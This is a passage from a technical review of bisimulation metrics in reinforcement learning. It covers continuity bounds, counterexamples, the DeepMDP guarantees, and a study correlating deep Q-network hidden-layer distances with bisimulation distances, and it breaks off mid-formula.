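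The learning error measures how far the agent is from solving the simplified problem. The abstraction error uses the lax distance to measure how much the simplification distorts the original problem. Reducing one error far below the other has little benefit, so Rosas proposes starting with a coarse abstraction and refining it once the learning error has fallen to the size of the abstraction error.

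Rosas tested the rule in Four Rooms, Taxi and DoorKey, and measured how much information the abstraction contained when the policy first became optimal. The effective number of state-action pairs at that point was 31.8% of the original in Four Rooms, 15.9% in Taxi and 13.3% in DoorKey. In Four Rooms the abstraction discarded mainly information about states. In Taxi it discarded mainly information about actions, because picking up and dropping off a passenger are useful in only a few places. Rosas explains that bisimulation preserves all information about values, but an agent can still choose the best action despite errors that don't change which action is best.

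He also examined a simulated network of machines arranged in a ring, where machines fail more often when their neighbours are down and an operator can restart one at a time. A ring of $N$ machines has $2^N$ states. As $N$ grew, a nearly optimal policy needed a smaller fraction of the full information. The abstract states were most informative about small patterns of failure among neighbouring machines and the total number of failures, which a human operator would probably look at too.

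These results show that an agent can behave perfectly even when its latent states match the bisimulation metric poorly. They don't show what a neural network would retain after ordinary training, because the environments are small, their dynamics are known, and an optimisation procedure built the abstractions. Zhang and colleagues prove that value functions, bisimulation relations and behavioural metrics carry over between an environment and its abstraction if the encoder meets their two conditions exactly, but they note that many useful abstractions do not. Good performance doesn't require a close match with the bisimulation metric, so finding one would be informative. A poor match could mean that the agent has learned too little, or only that it has kept no more than it needed to choose well.

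## The smoothness that bisimulation metrics guarantee and the smoothness they assume

A poor match with the metric can also come from the shape of the latent space. Comparing latent distances with bisimulation distances presupposes some kind of smoothness, so that a small change in one goes with a small change in the other. Most papers express this as Lipschitz continuity: the output of a function changes by at most a fixed multiple, the Lipschitz constant, of the change in its input. The literature on bisimulation contains three statements of this kind, and they differ a lot in how far one can rely on them:

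- Optimal action values are 1-Lipschitz in the bisimulation metric, meaning Lipschitz with a constant of 1. This is a theorem.
- Rewards and transitions are Lipschitz in the distance between observations, or between latent states. This is an assumption, and many environments violate it.
- The distance between latent states tracks the bisimulation distance. Designers either train an encoder to achieve this or assume it.

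### Values change no faster than bisimulation distance

The theorem says that for any states $s$ and $t$ and any action $a$,

$$|Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(t,a)| \le d(s,t)$$

Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro (2021), in *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning*, prove in a few lines that the optimal values of an action in states $s$ and $t$ differ by at most $d(s,t)$. The two values differ by at most the difference in immediate reward plus the discounted difference in the expected value of the next state. Ferns and colleagues had already shown that $V^*$ changes by at most 1 per unit of bisimulation distance. Moving probability from one state to another therefore changes the expected value by at most the amount moved times the distance between the states, so the expected values differ by at most $W_d$. Adding the reward difference to the discounted $W_d$ gives the expression inside the maximum that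 defines $d(s,t)$.

The proof doesn't involve observations or neural networks. The theorem holds even in an environment full of traps, because the metric puts states far apart when their rewards or transitions differ. The constant in the bound depends on how the metric is scaled. *DeepMDP* (Gelada, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) uses the version scaled by $1-\gamma$, in which the values can differ by up to $d(s,t)/(1-\gamma)$.

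Le Lan and colleagues state the same result for $Q^\pi$ and the policy-specific metric, but with that metric it holds only for the state values $V^\pi$. The metric gives no guarantee about actions that the policy doesn't take. For example, the two squares from earlier differ only in where a sideways step leads. They are at distance zero for a policy that always steps forward, yet the action values of stepping sideways are 9 and 0.

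### When small differences grow

The assumption about rewards and transitions starts from a different distance. Let $\rho(s,t)$ be the distance between two observations, for example between their pixels, or between two latent states. The assumption is that constants $L_R$ and $L_P$ exist such that, for every action,

$$|R(s,a)-R(t,a)| \le L_R\,\rho(s,t) \quad\text{and}\quad W_\rho\big(P(\cdot|s,a),P(\cdot|t,a)\big) \le L_P\,\rho(s,t)$$

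The constant $L_P$ limits how much one step can drive two states apart. If $\gamma L_P < 1$, then $Q^*$ is Lipschitz in $\rho$ with a constant of at most

$$L_R\big(1 + \gamma L_P + (\gamma L_P)^2 + \dots\big) = \frac{L_R}{1-\gamma L_P}$$

Each term stands for one time step. In the current step, the rewards of two states can differ by up to $L_R$ times the gap between the states. One step later, the gap may be up to $L_P$ times as large, and the discount multiplies the reward difference by $\gamma$.

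The result is very sensitive to the discount. Suppose $L_P = 1.05$, so that gaps can grow by 5% per step. With a discount of 0.9, $\gamma L_P$ is 0.945, and the Lipschitz constant of $Q^*$ is at most 18.2 times that of the reward, $L_R$. With a discount of 0.99, $\gamma L_P$ is 1.0395, so the terms grow and the sum gives no finite bound. Gelada and colleagues call the condition relatively strong, and point out that it is unnecessary if every run ends after a limited number of steps. But the bound can still be too large to be useful. For runs of 100 steps with a discount of 0.99, it is almost 1,200 times $L_R$.

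Without a bound, the values may still be smooth. If all rewards are equal, for example, so are all values. But the values can also become infinitely steep. One example is a pole whose tilt grows by 5% per step until it reaches a maximum of 1, with a penalty equal to the tilt at every step. A perfectly upright pole never incurs a penalty. With a discount of 0.99, a starting tilt of 0.01 leads to a total penalty of about 48, and a starting tilt of 0.0001, a hundred times smaller, still leads to about 19. The ratio of total penalty to starting tilt grows without limit as the starting tilt approaches zero. With a discount of 0.9, the total penalty would never exceed 18.2 times the starting tilt.

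### Which functions inherit continuity

Le Lan and colleagues distinguish four kinds of continuity. A function is locally continuous if, at each point, a small enough change in the input keeps the change in the output as small as one likes. It is uniformly continuous if the same "small enough" works at every point. It is locally Lipschitz if its steepness is bounded near each point, and uniformly Lipschitz if one bound holds everywhere. On the whole number line, $x^2$ is locally Lipschitz but not uniformly Lipschitz, because it keeps getting steeper. From 0 to 1, $\sqrt{x}$ is uniformly continuous but not locally Lipschitz, because it is infinitely steep at 0, much like the penalty for the tilting pole. Uniform Lipschitz continuity implies the other three kinds, and uniform continuity and local Lipschitz continuity each imply local continuity.

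For each kind of continuity, Le Lan and colleagues ask when the continuity of some functions implies that of others. If rewards and transitions are continuous, so is $Q^*$, and if $Q^*$ is continuous, so is $V^*$. For uniform Lipschitz continuity, the first implication also requires $\gamma L_P < 1$. Neither implication holds in reverse. For example, $V^*$ can be continuous when $Q^*$ is not. Suppose one action is worth 1 everywhere, while another is worth 0 to the left of some point and 0.5 to the right of it. $Q^*$ is discontinuous for the second action, but $V^*$ is 1 everywhere because an optimal agent never picks that action.

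Their counterexample for the other step contains a slip. They make the reward for one action jump but overlook that this reward is part of that action's own value. A counterexample that works has states like $p$ everywhere to the left of a boundary and states like $q$ everywhere to the right. $Q^*$ is then 1 on both sides, although rewards and transitions both change abruptly at the boundary. So a critic's output varying smoothly across the latent space is no evidence that the dynamics do.

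The values of a fixed policy need stronger conditions to be smooth. $Q^\pi$ and $V^\pi$ are guaranteed to be continuous only if the policy is continuous too, and the guarantee of Lipschitz continuity requires $\gamma L_P (1+L_\pi) < 1$, where $L_\pi$ is the policy's Lipschitz constant. With a discount of 0.9 and $L_P = 1$, $L_\pi$ must be below about 0.11.

Continuity is even more restrictive for deterministic policies with discrete actions. Two different actions are a distance of 1 apart, so a continuous policy must choose the same action throughout a neighbourhood of each state. If the state space is connected (all in one piece), these neighbourhoods overlap and the policy must choose the same action everywhere, so any useful policy of this type is discontinuous somewhere.

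An optimal policy can switch abruptly between actions without making $V^*$ discontinuous, as long as $Q^*$ is continuous, because the two actions are equally good where the policy switches. Under a suboptimal policy, the value function can jump at the switch. For example, if one action has value $s$ in state $s$ and another has value $s+1$, and the policy switches from the worse to the better at $s=0$, then $V^\pi$ jumps by 1 there. A half-trained agent's true value function can therefore have jumps even in a smooth environment.

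### Cliffs, locked doors and contact

Suppose a robot is about to drive forward exactly one metre. If the edge of a cliff is 101 cm away, the robot stays on top and the action is worth 9. If the edge is 99 cm away, the robot falls and the action is worth 0, although the two camera images are almost identical. The values would still differ by 9 if the distances were 100.1 and 99.9 cm, or closer still to one metre, so no Lipschitz constant is large enough. If the distance driven instead varies randomly around one metre with a standard deviation of 5 cm, the chance of falling changes gradually with the distance to the edge, and the value never changes by more than about 72 per metre.

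Gelada and colleagues describe the same effect in Pong, using two frames that differ only in the position of the player's paddle. If the game were deterministic, the optimal value would be a step function of that position, since the paddle either reaches the ball or misses it. Noise in the dynamics turns the step into a steep curve. They drew these curves as an illustration and did not calculate them from the game.

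Noise doesn't help when two states look almost the same but lead to different outcomes. Suppose two images differ only in a small light that shows whether a door is locked. The light may cover ten pixels out of tens of thousands, but the agent can enter the next room in only one of the two cases. The encoder can solve this problem by placing the two images far apart in the latent space, so the dynamics can be smooth in the latent distance without being smooth in the pixel distance.

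Physical contact can cause both jumps and rapid growth. Lowering a gripper's sideways sweep by a millimetre can make it knock over a cup it would otherwise have missed. When billiard balls collide, a small error in direction becomes several times larger with each collision, but without a jump. If the error grows fivefold per collision and the discount is 0.9, then $\gamma L_P = 4.5$, far beyond the limit.

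Rewards and transitions are always Lipschitz with respect to the bisimulation metric. The formula for $d(s,t)$ adds the reward difference and $\gamma W_d$, so neither term can exceed $d(s,t)$. Hence $L_R \le 1$ and $L_P \le 1/\gamma$, even at the edge of a cliff. An encoder that reproduced bisimulation distances exactly would give the latent space smooth dynamics, because it would place similar observations far apart wherever their futures differ greatly.

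### Distances that don't fit into a Euclidean space

Exact reproduction can be impossible, however large the latent space is. The following example was worked out here and doesn't come from the literature. Four states, $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$, all lead to the same end state whatever the agent does. They differ only in the rewards for three actions:

| State | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
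| $A$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $B$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $C$ | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| $D$ | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Because the next state is always the same, the bisimulation distance between two states is the largest difference in their rewards over all actions. $B$, $C$ and $D$ are at distance 2 from one another and at distance 1 from $A$. In Euclidean space, a point at distance 1 from both $B$ and $C$, which are 2 apart, must be their midpoint. $A$ would have to be the midpoint of $B$ and $C$, and also of $B$ and $D$, which would make $C$ and $D$ the same point, although they should be 2 apart. Rescaling all distances doesn't help, because the contradiction depends only on their ratio.

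The best Euclidean arrangement places $B$, $C$ and $D$ at the corners of an equilateral triangle and $A$ at its centre. The corners are then 1.73 times as far from each other as from the centre, instead of twice as far, and no Euclidean arrangement can make all these ratios larger. The original distances fit in a space where distance is the largest difference in any coordinate. In that space, each state's three rewards can serve directly as its latent vector.

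The policy-specific metric has the same problem. Suppose there is a single action and the discount is 0.9. One state never leads to a reward, while three others each lead to a single reward, of 1 immediately, 10/9 after one step and about 1.23 after two steps, respectively. The discounted reward differences again put the three rewarded states at distance 1 from the unrewarded state and 2 from each other. An imperfect match with Euclidean latent distances therefore doesn't prove that the encoder has lost information. A comparison that only ranks the distances would not penalise an encoder that places the rewarded states in an equilateral triangle around the unrewarded one, since they are still farther from each other than from the centre.

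### From nearby latent states to similar behaviour

Tracking the metric less exactly could mean that states with similar behaviour have nearby latent states:

$$\|\phi(s)-\phi(t)\| \le C\, d(s,t)$$

An encoder that maps every state to the same vector satisfies the requirement that states that behave alike have nearby latent states. Someone inspecting an agent also needs the converse, that states with nearby latent states behave alike. Otherwise, two situations could look the same in the activations even though one leads to a reward and the other to a trap.

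Gelada and colleagues prove a version of the converse. A DeepMDP consists of an encoder $\phi$ and a model that predicts rewards and next latent states from the current latent state and the action. Let $\varepsilon_R$ be the model's largest error in predicting the reward, over all states and actions, and $\varepsilon_P$ the largest Wasserstein distance between the predicted and actual distributions of the next latent state. They assume that the model's reward and transition functions are Lipschitz in the latent distance, with constants $K_R$ and $K_P$, and that $\gamma K_P < 1$. Without their factor of $1-\gamma$, the theorem says

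$$d(s,t) \le \kappa\,\|\phi(s)-\phi(t)\| + \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\big(\varepsilon_R + \gamma\kappa\,\varepsilon_P\big), \qquad \kappa = \frac{K_R}{1-\gamma K_P}$$

The model predicts similar rewards for nearby latent states, and each prediction is off by at most $\varepsilon_R$, so the true rewards differ by at most $K_R$ times the latent distance plus $2\varepsilon_R$. The same reasoning bounds the distance between the next latent states. Applying both bounds at every step and summing the discounted results gives the formula.

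The errors can easily dominate the bound. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, both Lipschitz constants are 1, and both errors are 0.01. With a discount of 0.9, the bound allows two states with exactly the same latent vector to have a bisimulation distance of up to 2, the distance between $p$ and $q$. The largest possible distance in such an environment is 10, so the bound still rules out distances between 2 and 10 for these states. With a discount of 0.99, the bound excludes nothing, because it allows a distance of 200 when the largest possible distance is 100.

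The condition $\gamma K_P < 1$ can also rule out a perfect encoder. In the environment with the goal $g$, the dead end $z$ and the two states $x$ and $y$ that lead to them, an encoder that places $z$ at 0, $y$ at 7.2, $x$ at 9 and $g$ at 10 on a line reproduces all bisimulation distances. The distance between $x$ and $y$ is then 1.8, and the Wasserstein distance between their next states is 2. Hence $K_P$ is at least $2/1.8 = 1/\gamma$, so $\gamma K_P \geq 1$ and the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary for nearby latent states to behave alike.

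A network can also meet these conditions without having learned much. Suppose an encoder gives each of the grid robot's 160 states an arbitrary code, with all codes equally far apart. A lookup table on these codes can predict rewards and next codes without error, and its $K_P$ is at most 1, because no two codes are farther apart than any other two. Nearby latent states then trivially behave alike, because different states are never nearby. But states that behave alike should also be close together, and these codes place states that differ only in wall colour as far apart as any others. An inspector needs to check both directions, because either is easy to satisfy alone.

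### Worst cases and averages

The theorem uses the largest errors over all states and actions, which nobody can measure in a large environment. Networks are trained to minimise average errors over the situations they encounter. Gelada and colleagues only speculate that a similar link to bisimulation holds for average errors, and say that it would require a generalised metric. They prove a version for values, but it divides the error by how often the policy visits the states being compared. Suppose the weighted sum of the average reward and transition errors is 0.001 and the discount is 0.9. If the policy spends one step in 10,000 in each of two states with the same latent vector, the upper bound on the difference between their values is 200, although values in an environment with rewards between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 10.

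In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) describe a practical form of this problem. A learned simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still get one crucial transition wrong, and a policy trained in it may learn to exploit that error repeatedly. They therefore train the model against the policy whose value it estimates least accurately. In continuous control tasks, this reduced prediction error in strategically important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. Their method targets accurate values and doesn't guarantee anything about latent distances, but the same kind of rare error could undermine an inspection. For example, a model might give two states on either side of a locked door the same latent vector without noticeably raising its average error.

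Gelada and colleagues tested their approach in DonutWorld, where an agent earns rewards by running clockwise around a track. The encoder had to compress each 32×32-pixel image into two numbers. Heat maps of latent distance showed that the encoder had recovered the agent's position. In a version with four identical tracks, it mapped corresponding positions on different tracks to almost the same latent state, as bisimulation requires.

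Early in training, however, the encoder tended to map everything to nearly the same vector, because the next latent state is then trivial to predict. It stopped doing so only because rewards can't be predicted from a constant vector. In an environment without rewards, like the museum, nothing in this training objective would have corrected the problem.

For environments with abrupt dynamics, Gelada and colleagues suggest replacing the Wasserstein distance in the transition error. With total variation, the guarantee that the model predicts values accurately requires only bounded rewards. With the energy distance, the guarantee depends more on how much the values change across the whole latent space than on how steeply they change at any one point, which suits a value function with a single abrupt change. But their guarantees about the representation, including the link to bisimulation, require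 the Wasserstein distance, so a designer who switches to improve value predictions loses the guarantees that someone inspecting the model would need.

### Why the bisimulation metric generalises poorly

A metric can guarantee continuity without being useful. Le Lan and colleagues note that if every state is at distance 1 from every other, all bounded functions are Lipschitz, but knowing about one state tells the agent nothing about any other. A useful metric must also place some states close together. One way to do this is to merge states whose values differ by at most some margin, such as 0.1, and treat merged states as being at distance zero. But two merged states could then have values of 7.2 and 7.25, and a continuous function must have the same value at states that are at distance zero, so continuity is no longer guaranteed. Such an abstraction can still be useful in practice, because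 the error within a group never exceeds the margin.

To see how much this matters, Le Lan and colleagues generated 100 random decision problems, called Garnet MDPs, each with 200 states and 5 actions. For every state and action, they randomly drew the reward, the number of possible next states, which states those were, and their probabilities. They compared several metrics, including $\max_a |Q^*(s,a)-Q^*(t,a)|$, which measures only the difference in optimal action values. For each metric, they revealed the optimal values of some states and estimated the value of every other state by copying that of the nearest known state. They repeated this 50 times for each problem.

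The bisimulation metric did poorly overall. Lax bisimulation, which can match different actions to each other, gave the best estimates of $V^*$ but failed for $Q^*$, whose continuity it doesn't guarantee. For $Q^*$, the metric based on optimal action values did particularly well, and a metric based on 50 sampled policies also beat bisimulation. Le Lan and colleagues explain that bisimulation is too conservative, because it treats states as different whenever some sequence of actions can distinguish them.

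The comparison was somewhat uneven, since a metric calculated from $Q^*$ has an advantage in predicting $Q^*$. Random rewards and transitions also leave almost no two states exactly alike, whereas real environments often contain repeated structure. The conservatism of bisimulation is still useful for detecting a world model, because a metric based only on optimal values puts $p$ and $q$ at distance zero.

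The bisimulation metric also takes a lot of computation. According to Le Lan and colleagues, the work of finding the groups of bisimilar states grows with the cube of the number of states, while the work of calculating the metric grows with the fifth power times a logarithmic factor. Doubling the number of states therefore multiplies the work for the metric by more than 32. The policy-specific version removes only the factor for the number of actions. In a small environment with many equivalent states, finding the groups first and calculating distances only between them reduces the work. For the grid robot, this reduces 160 states to 8 groups, and the fifth power from about 105 billion to 32,768.

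### The same information in a different arrangement

An encoder can keep all the information an agent needs without arranging it smoothly. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Allen, Parikh and colleagues, 2021) studies Markov abstractions, in which the current abstract state predicts what comes next as well as the full history does. Shuffling the codes of such an abstraction leaves it Markov, because each new code still corresponds to one old code.

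In an appendix, Allen and colleagues trained two agents on a navigation task in a 6×6 grid. One received its true coordinates, and the other received coordinates that had been shuffled among the squares. Across 300 runs each, the agent with the shuffled coordinates learned significantly worse, although both had the same information. In the original grid, away from the goal, a move never increases the distance between two positions, so $L_P$ is 1. In a shuffled grid, a single move can take two positions with adjacent coordinates to opposite corners, so $L_P$ can be as high as 7.1. With their discount factor of 0.9, the bound is 10 times $L_R$ in the first case, and there may be no bound in the second. The network probably learned more slowly because it had to fit a much less smooth value function.

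Allen and colleagues therefore offer an optional smoothness term for training, which penalises consecutive latent states that are more than a set distance apart. In six simulated control tasks, removing the term tended to reduce performance, but in one of them, Cheetah, the agent without it learned fastest early on. The term pulls together the states just before and just after a fall from a cliff because they are consecutive, even though the bisimulation metric may put them far apart.

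The shuffled grid also shows that a representation can do well on a probe but poorly on a comparison of distances. A sufficiently flexible probe could recover the agent's exact position from the shuffled coordinates, but the distances between those coordinates would match the bisimulation metric poorly.

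## Comparing an ordinary agent's latent states with the bisimulation metric

Albers and colleagues compared latent distances with bisimulation distances in deep Q-networks, which are model-free. Ordinary training does not reward these networks for matching the bisimulation metric, so any match is a by-product. This is early evidence from tiny environments. *Learning What to Attend to* (Albers, 2020), the master's thesis behind the paper, describes the same analysis in several more tiny environments. The largest for which it mentions an exact metric has 500 states.

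Most other work uses the metric as a training target. The survey by Echchahed and Castro presents it as a way to learn better representations. According to *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, the typical method minimises the squared difference between latent distances and policy-specific bisimulation distances. *PAMD* (2026) also describes encoders that learn to match a behavioural distance. A non-exhaustive search found no studies from 2025 or 2026 that measure agents trained without such a target.

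### A correlation over all pairs of states

The method requires full knowledge of the environment. Albers and colleagues calculate the exact bisimulation distance $d_{ij}$ for every pair of states $i$ and $j$. They then feed each state to the network, record the activations $z_i$ in one layer, and calculate the Euclidean distances $e_{ij} = \|z_i - z_j\|$. The result is the Pearson correlation between the two lists of distances:

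$$r = \frac{\sum_{i<j}(e_{ij}-\bar{e})(d_{ij}-\bar{d})}{\sqrt{\sum_{i<j}(e_{ij}-\bar{e})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i<j}(d_{ij}-\bar{d})^2}}$$

where $\bar{e}$ and $\bar{d}$ are averages over all pairs. The correlation is 1 if the latent distance rises with the bisimulation distance along a perfectly straight line, and 0 if there is no linear relationship. Albers and colleagues define the ideal representation as one with $r = 1$.

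They calculate two more correlations by replacing $d_{ij}$ with simpler distances:

| Correlation | Distance between states $s$ and $t$ | What a high value suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Bisimulation | $d(s,t)$ | The layer arranges states by rewards and transitions |
| Reward | $\max_a \lvert R(s,a)-R(t,a)\rvert$ | The layer arranges states by immediate reward |
| $Q^*$ | $\max_a \lvert Q^*(s,a)-Q^*(t,a)\rvert$ | The layer is close to a $Q^*$-irrelevance abstraction, which groups states by optimal action values |

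The $Q^*$ correlation matters because the output layer of a deep Q-network has to represent action values, which may lead the hidden layers to reflect those values too.

The main environment is the robot's 3×3 grid. With the four headings on the centre square included, it has 36 situations, which the five wall colours turn into 180 states and 16,110 pairs. The network receives the situation as 36 numbers, one of which is 1 and the rest 0. Albers and colleagues encoded the wall colour in three ways and calculated the bisimulation correlation of the raw input for each:

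| Encoding of the wall colour | Values | Bisimulation correlation of the raw input |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 | 0.251 |
| One-hot | Five numbers, one of which is 1 | 0.087 |
| Unscaled | 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 | 0.015 |

Inputs for two different situations are always at least 1.41 apart. A change of colour alone moves the input by at most 1 in the scaled encoding, by 1.41 in the one-hot encoding and by up to 4 in the unscaled one. The scaled encoding therefore partly merges states that differ only in colour before the network learns anything.

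### Three overlapping phases of learning

Albers and colleagues illustrate the learning process with a network that has one hidden layer of 50 units and receives the one-hot encoding. A deep Q-network updates its action values using an estimate of the next state's value, which it takes from an older copy of itself called the target network. Albers and colleagues replaced this copy every 50 episodes.

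In the first phase, the network groups states by reward. Before the first replacement of the target network, only immediate rewards matter, and the hidden layer separates states where driving forward reaches the centre from all other states. The reward correlation peaks at this point. After the first replacement, states two actions away from the reward form a separate cluster and the reward correlation drops. It drops again with the next few replacements, as the network learns to distinguish states further from the reward.

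The second phase overlaps with the first. The bisimulation correlation rises early in training but never reaches 1. Albers found that it was typically higher in the hidden layer than in the input or output layer, so the hidden layer was more than an intermediate step between them.

In the third phase, the network gradually shifts towards grouping states by their action values. After roughly 150 to 200 episodes, the $Q^*$ correlation starts rising again after a plateau and ends near 1 once the network has settled on the optimal policy. Meanwhile, the bisimulation correlation falls.

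Bisimulation and $Q^*$-irrelevance produce the same groups in this grid, and Albers points out that the drift changes only the distances between groups. The drift therefore need not mean that the network learns how its environment works and then forgets part of it. The distances between groups can still have a large effect on the bisimulation correlation. Suppose the hidden layer consisted of only two activations, the optimal values of driving forward and rotating. It would merge all bisimilar states and no others, yet with a discount of 0.9 its bisimulation correlation would be about −0.1. The main reason is that the end state has a value of zero, far from the values of all other states, whereas the bisimulation metric places it closer to them than they are to each other.

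In an 8×8 version of FrozenLake, where the agent has to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes, the bisimulation correlation rose in the third phase instead of falling. Albers explains that the distances between optimal action values are more similar to the bisimulation distances in this environment. Whether the correlation rises or falls late in training may therefore depend more on the geometry of the environment than on what the network has learned.

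The rise in the second phase could also have a simple explanation: the network may be grouping states by rewards further and further ahead. Bisimilar states in the grid share their optimal values, so such a network will also group them together. Albers tested this with an augmented grid that contains a copy of every situation outside the centre. In the copy, the best action works as before, but the other action ends the run and immediately gives a reward equal to that action's value in the original. Each situation and its copy therefore have the same optimal action values but are not bisimilar.

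The bisimulation correlation also rose early in training in the augmented grid. But only about one pair in twenty consists of an original and a copy with the same values, so the correlation could rise without the network distinguishing the two. Comparing latent distances within only those pairs would be a more direct test of whether the network keeps information about the dynamics that isn't needed for the values.

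### Layer size and input encoding

The network's peak correlation with the bisimulation metric was highest when its hidden layer was just large enough to learn the optimal policy, and lower for larger layers. Albers and colleagues suggest that larger layers can learn the right action values without grouping equivalent states. By the end of training, larger layers had the higher correlation, because small layers have to arrange states largely by action value for the output layer to work. These trends are weak. With the one-hot encoding, layer size had a correlation of −0.118 with the peak bisimulation correlation, 0.272 with the final one and −0.199 with the final $Q^*$ correlation.

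In large layers, the peak bisimulation correlation also depended on the input encoding. It was highest with the scaled encoding and lowest with the unscaled one, the same order as for the raw inputs. A network with spare capacity apparently merges few states unless the input encoding makes them easy to merge.

Albers also tried giving the network the robot's coordinates and heading as plain numbers. A single layer cannot group the bisimilar situations from this input, because no straight boundary separates them from the rest. The hidden layer instead kept the layout of the grid almost unchanged. The network could still learn the optimal policy, but it needed more than 20 hidden units, compared with fewer than 5 when each situation had its own input. Networks with three hidden layers didn't group the bisimilar situations in any layer. The layout in the hidden layer came from the input. Most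 people would say that a layer which preserves this layout contains a better map than one that merges the four sides, even though it matches the bisimulation metric less well.

### Weaknesses of the correlation

The correlation between latent and bisimulation distances can be 1 even when the network gives bisimilar states different latent states. Suppose $x$ and $x'$ are bisimilar and $y$ is at bisimulation distance 1 from both. If the latent distance is 1 between $x$ and $x'$ and 2 between $y$ and either of them, each latent distance equals the bisimulation distance plus 1, so the correlation is 1.

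In the 3×3 grid, a layer with a perfect correlation couldn't merge any states, because the grid's bisimulation distances, like those between the states $A$ to $D$ earlier, don't fit into any Euclidean space. With a discount of 0.9, the end state is at distance 1 from the middle of the top row facing down, 0.81 from the top left corner facing right, and 0.66 from that corner facing down. The middle of the top row is at distance 1.81 from the corner facing right and 1.66 from the corner facing down. These last two distances are exactly the sums of the distances to and from the end state, so in a Euclidean space both corner states would have to lie on the same straight line beyond the end state, 0.15 apart. But they are at least 0.81 apart in the metric, because driving forward, rotating and driving forward again earns the reward from only one of them. A correlation of exactly 1 would therefore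 need a constant added to every distance, which would keep all 180 states separate. No training method could produce a layer for this grid that both merges bisimilar states and has a correlation of 1, although Albers and colleagues conclude from the lack of a perfect match that standard training doesn't produce ideal representations.

The correlation is also a poor test of whether the network ignores the wall colour, because only 360 of the 16,110 pairs (about 2%) differ in colour alone. A more informative measure would be the average latent distance within these pairs divided by the average latent distance between states that aren't bisimilar. This ratio would be zero if the network ignored the colour completely and positive if it didn't, even if the distances included a constant offset.

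The 16,110 pairs of states are not independent. Moving a single latent state changes 179 distances, and the bisimulation distances take at most 37 different values because the states form only nine groups. Treating the pairs as separate observations would therefore greatly overstate the certainty of the result. Albers and colleagues avoid this by calculating confidence intervals from repeated training runs, but often from only five.

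The raw input and the same network before training are essential controls. Albers reports both in places, and they change the interpretation considerably. One network trained on the unscaled encoding ended with a bisimulation correlation of 0.11. This is less than half the correlation of the raw scaled input, which involves no learning, but well above the 0.015 of the network's own unscaled input. The gain over the appropriate baseline is therefore more meaningful than the correlation itself. A third useful control would be to randomly reassign latent states to situations and measure the correlations that arise by chance.

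Computing the exact metric is also feasible only in small environments. For a 5×5 grid with 500 states, it took several days on a university computing cluster. For larger environments, Albers and colleagues suggest Castro's approximation, in which a neural network learns to estimate the distances from sampled transitions.

### Pushing a network towards the metric

To find out whether a closer match is useful, Albers and colleagues added an auxiliary loss, a second training signal alongside the one for action values. For each state, it calculates a target for the activations:

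$$z_i^* = z_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j \neq i}\big(c\,d_{ij} - \|z_i - z_j\|\big)\,\frac{z_i - z_j}{\|z_i - z_j\|}$$

The constant $c$ sets the scale of the latent space. The targets move two latent states apart if they are too close and together if they are too far apart, with each state making half the correction. The loss is the squared difference between $z_i$ and $z_i^*$, which worked better than penalising errors in the distances directly.

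In a network with a hidden layer of 10 units and the unscaled encoding, the loss raised the final bisimulation correlation from 0.11 to 0.98. The layer therefore had enough capacity to match the metric closely, but ordinary training didn't produce that match. Because the loss uses distances the researchers calculated from the true rewards and transitions, the higher correlation is not evidence that the network learned the dynamics on its own.

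The loss can also speed up learning. In a 4×4 version of FrozenLake, a network with 50 hidden units found the true action values almost twice as fast with the loss. Substitutes that take less compute than the exact metric helped early in training but didn't lead to significantly earlier convergence.

Albers and colleagues then tested two kinds of generalisation. For the first, they drew 1,000 new values of the irrelevant feature from ranges up to 1,000 times as wide as in training, and counted how often the network still chose the best action. Networks trained with the auxiliary loss usually did better, with three exceptions:

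- When the range was very wide, they did worse than ordinary networks.
- Networks with large hidden layers, such as 65 units, coped less well with wide ranges than smaller ones. The researchers had phased out the loss before the end of training, and these networks then began to distinguish the irrelevant values again.
- Networks with only 5 hidden units did worse on narrow ranges, because the loss sometimes prevented them from learning the optimal policy in the first place. Only Albers reports this exception.

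The failure on very wide ranges probably results from the distances the metric prescribes. When states are arranged by optimal action values, situations that call for different actions are 0.333 apart on average, and those that call for the same action are 0.175 apart. When they are arranged by the bisimulation metric, the two averages are almost equal, at 0.144 and 0.141. If a network still reacts slightly to the irrelevant feature, an extreme value of that feature can then more easily push a latent state towards situations that call for a different action. A network that ignored the feature completely would not have this problem under either arrangement.

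In the second test, Albers and colleagues froze the hidden layer, reset the output layer and retrained it on a grid with modified dynamics. In one version, rotating in four bisimilar situations led to either of two situations with equal probability. Among ordinary networks, those with a hidden layer closer to the bisimulation metric and further from the $Q^*$ arrangement tended to learn the new action values more accurately. This comparison is hard to interpret because the networks also differed in size, and larger networks have a separate advantage. Comparing networks of the same size with and without the auxiliary loss is cleaner, and the loss helped all except those with very small hidden layers. Albers found smaller gains when the networks also kept their trained output layer.

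In all of these modified environments, however, two states had the same new action values exactly when they had the same old ones. Grouping states by their old values would have kept every distinction the network needed, so the advantage must have come from how the groups were arranged. Testing whether a network benefits from the extra information that bisimulation preserves would require changing the environment so that states with equal old values have different new ones.

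## Representations trained to match a behavioural metric

Albers and colleagues could push a small network towards the bisimulation metric because they had already calculated every distance. Nobody can calculate these distances beforehand for an agent that learns from camera images, so the agent has to estimate them from experience while it trains. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) compares five methods that do so and shows that all five try to make the encoder an isometric embedding, a mapping into the latent space that preserves all distances.

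### The common recipe

The agent stores its experience in a replay buffer, a memory of past steps. One round of training then has four parts:

1. Draw two steps from the buffer, each with an observation, an action, a reward and the next observation.
2. Encode both observations and measure the distance between their latent states.
3. Estimate the behavioural distance by adding the difference between the two rewards to the discounted distance between the next latent states, which usually come from a learned transition model.
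4. Adjust the encoder to bring the latent distance closer to this estimate.

With $\hat{P}$ for the transition model and $D$ for the distance between two predicted distributions, the training signal is

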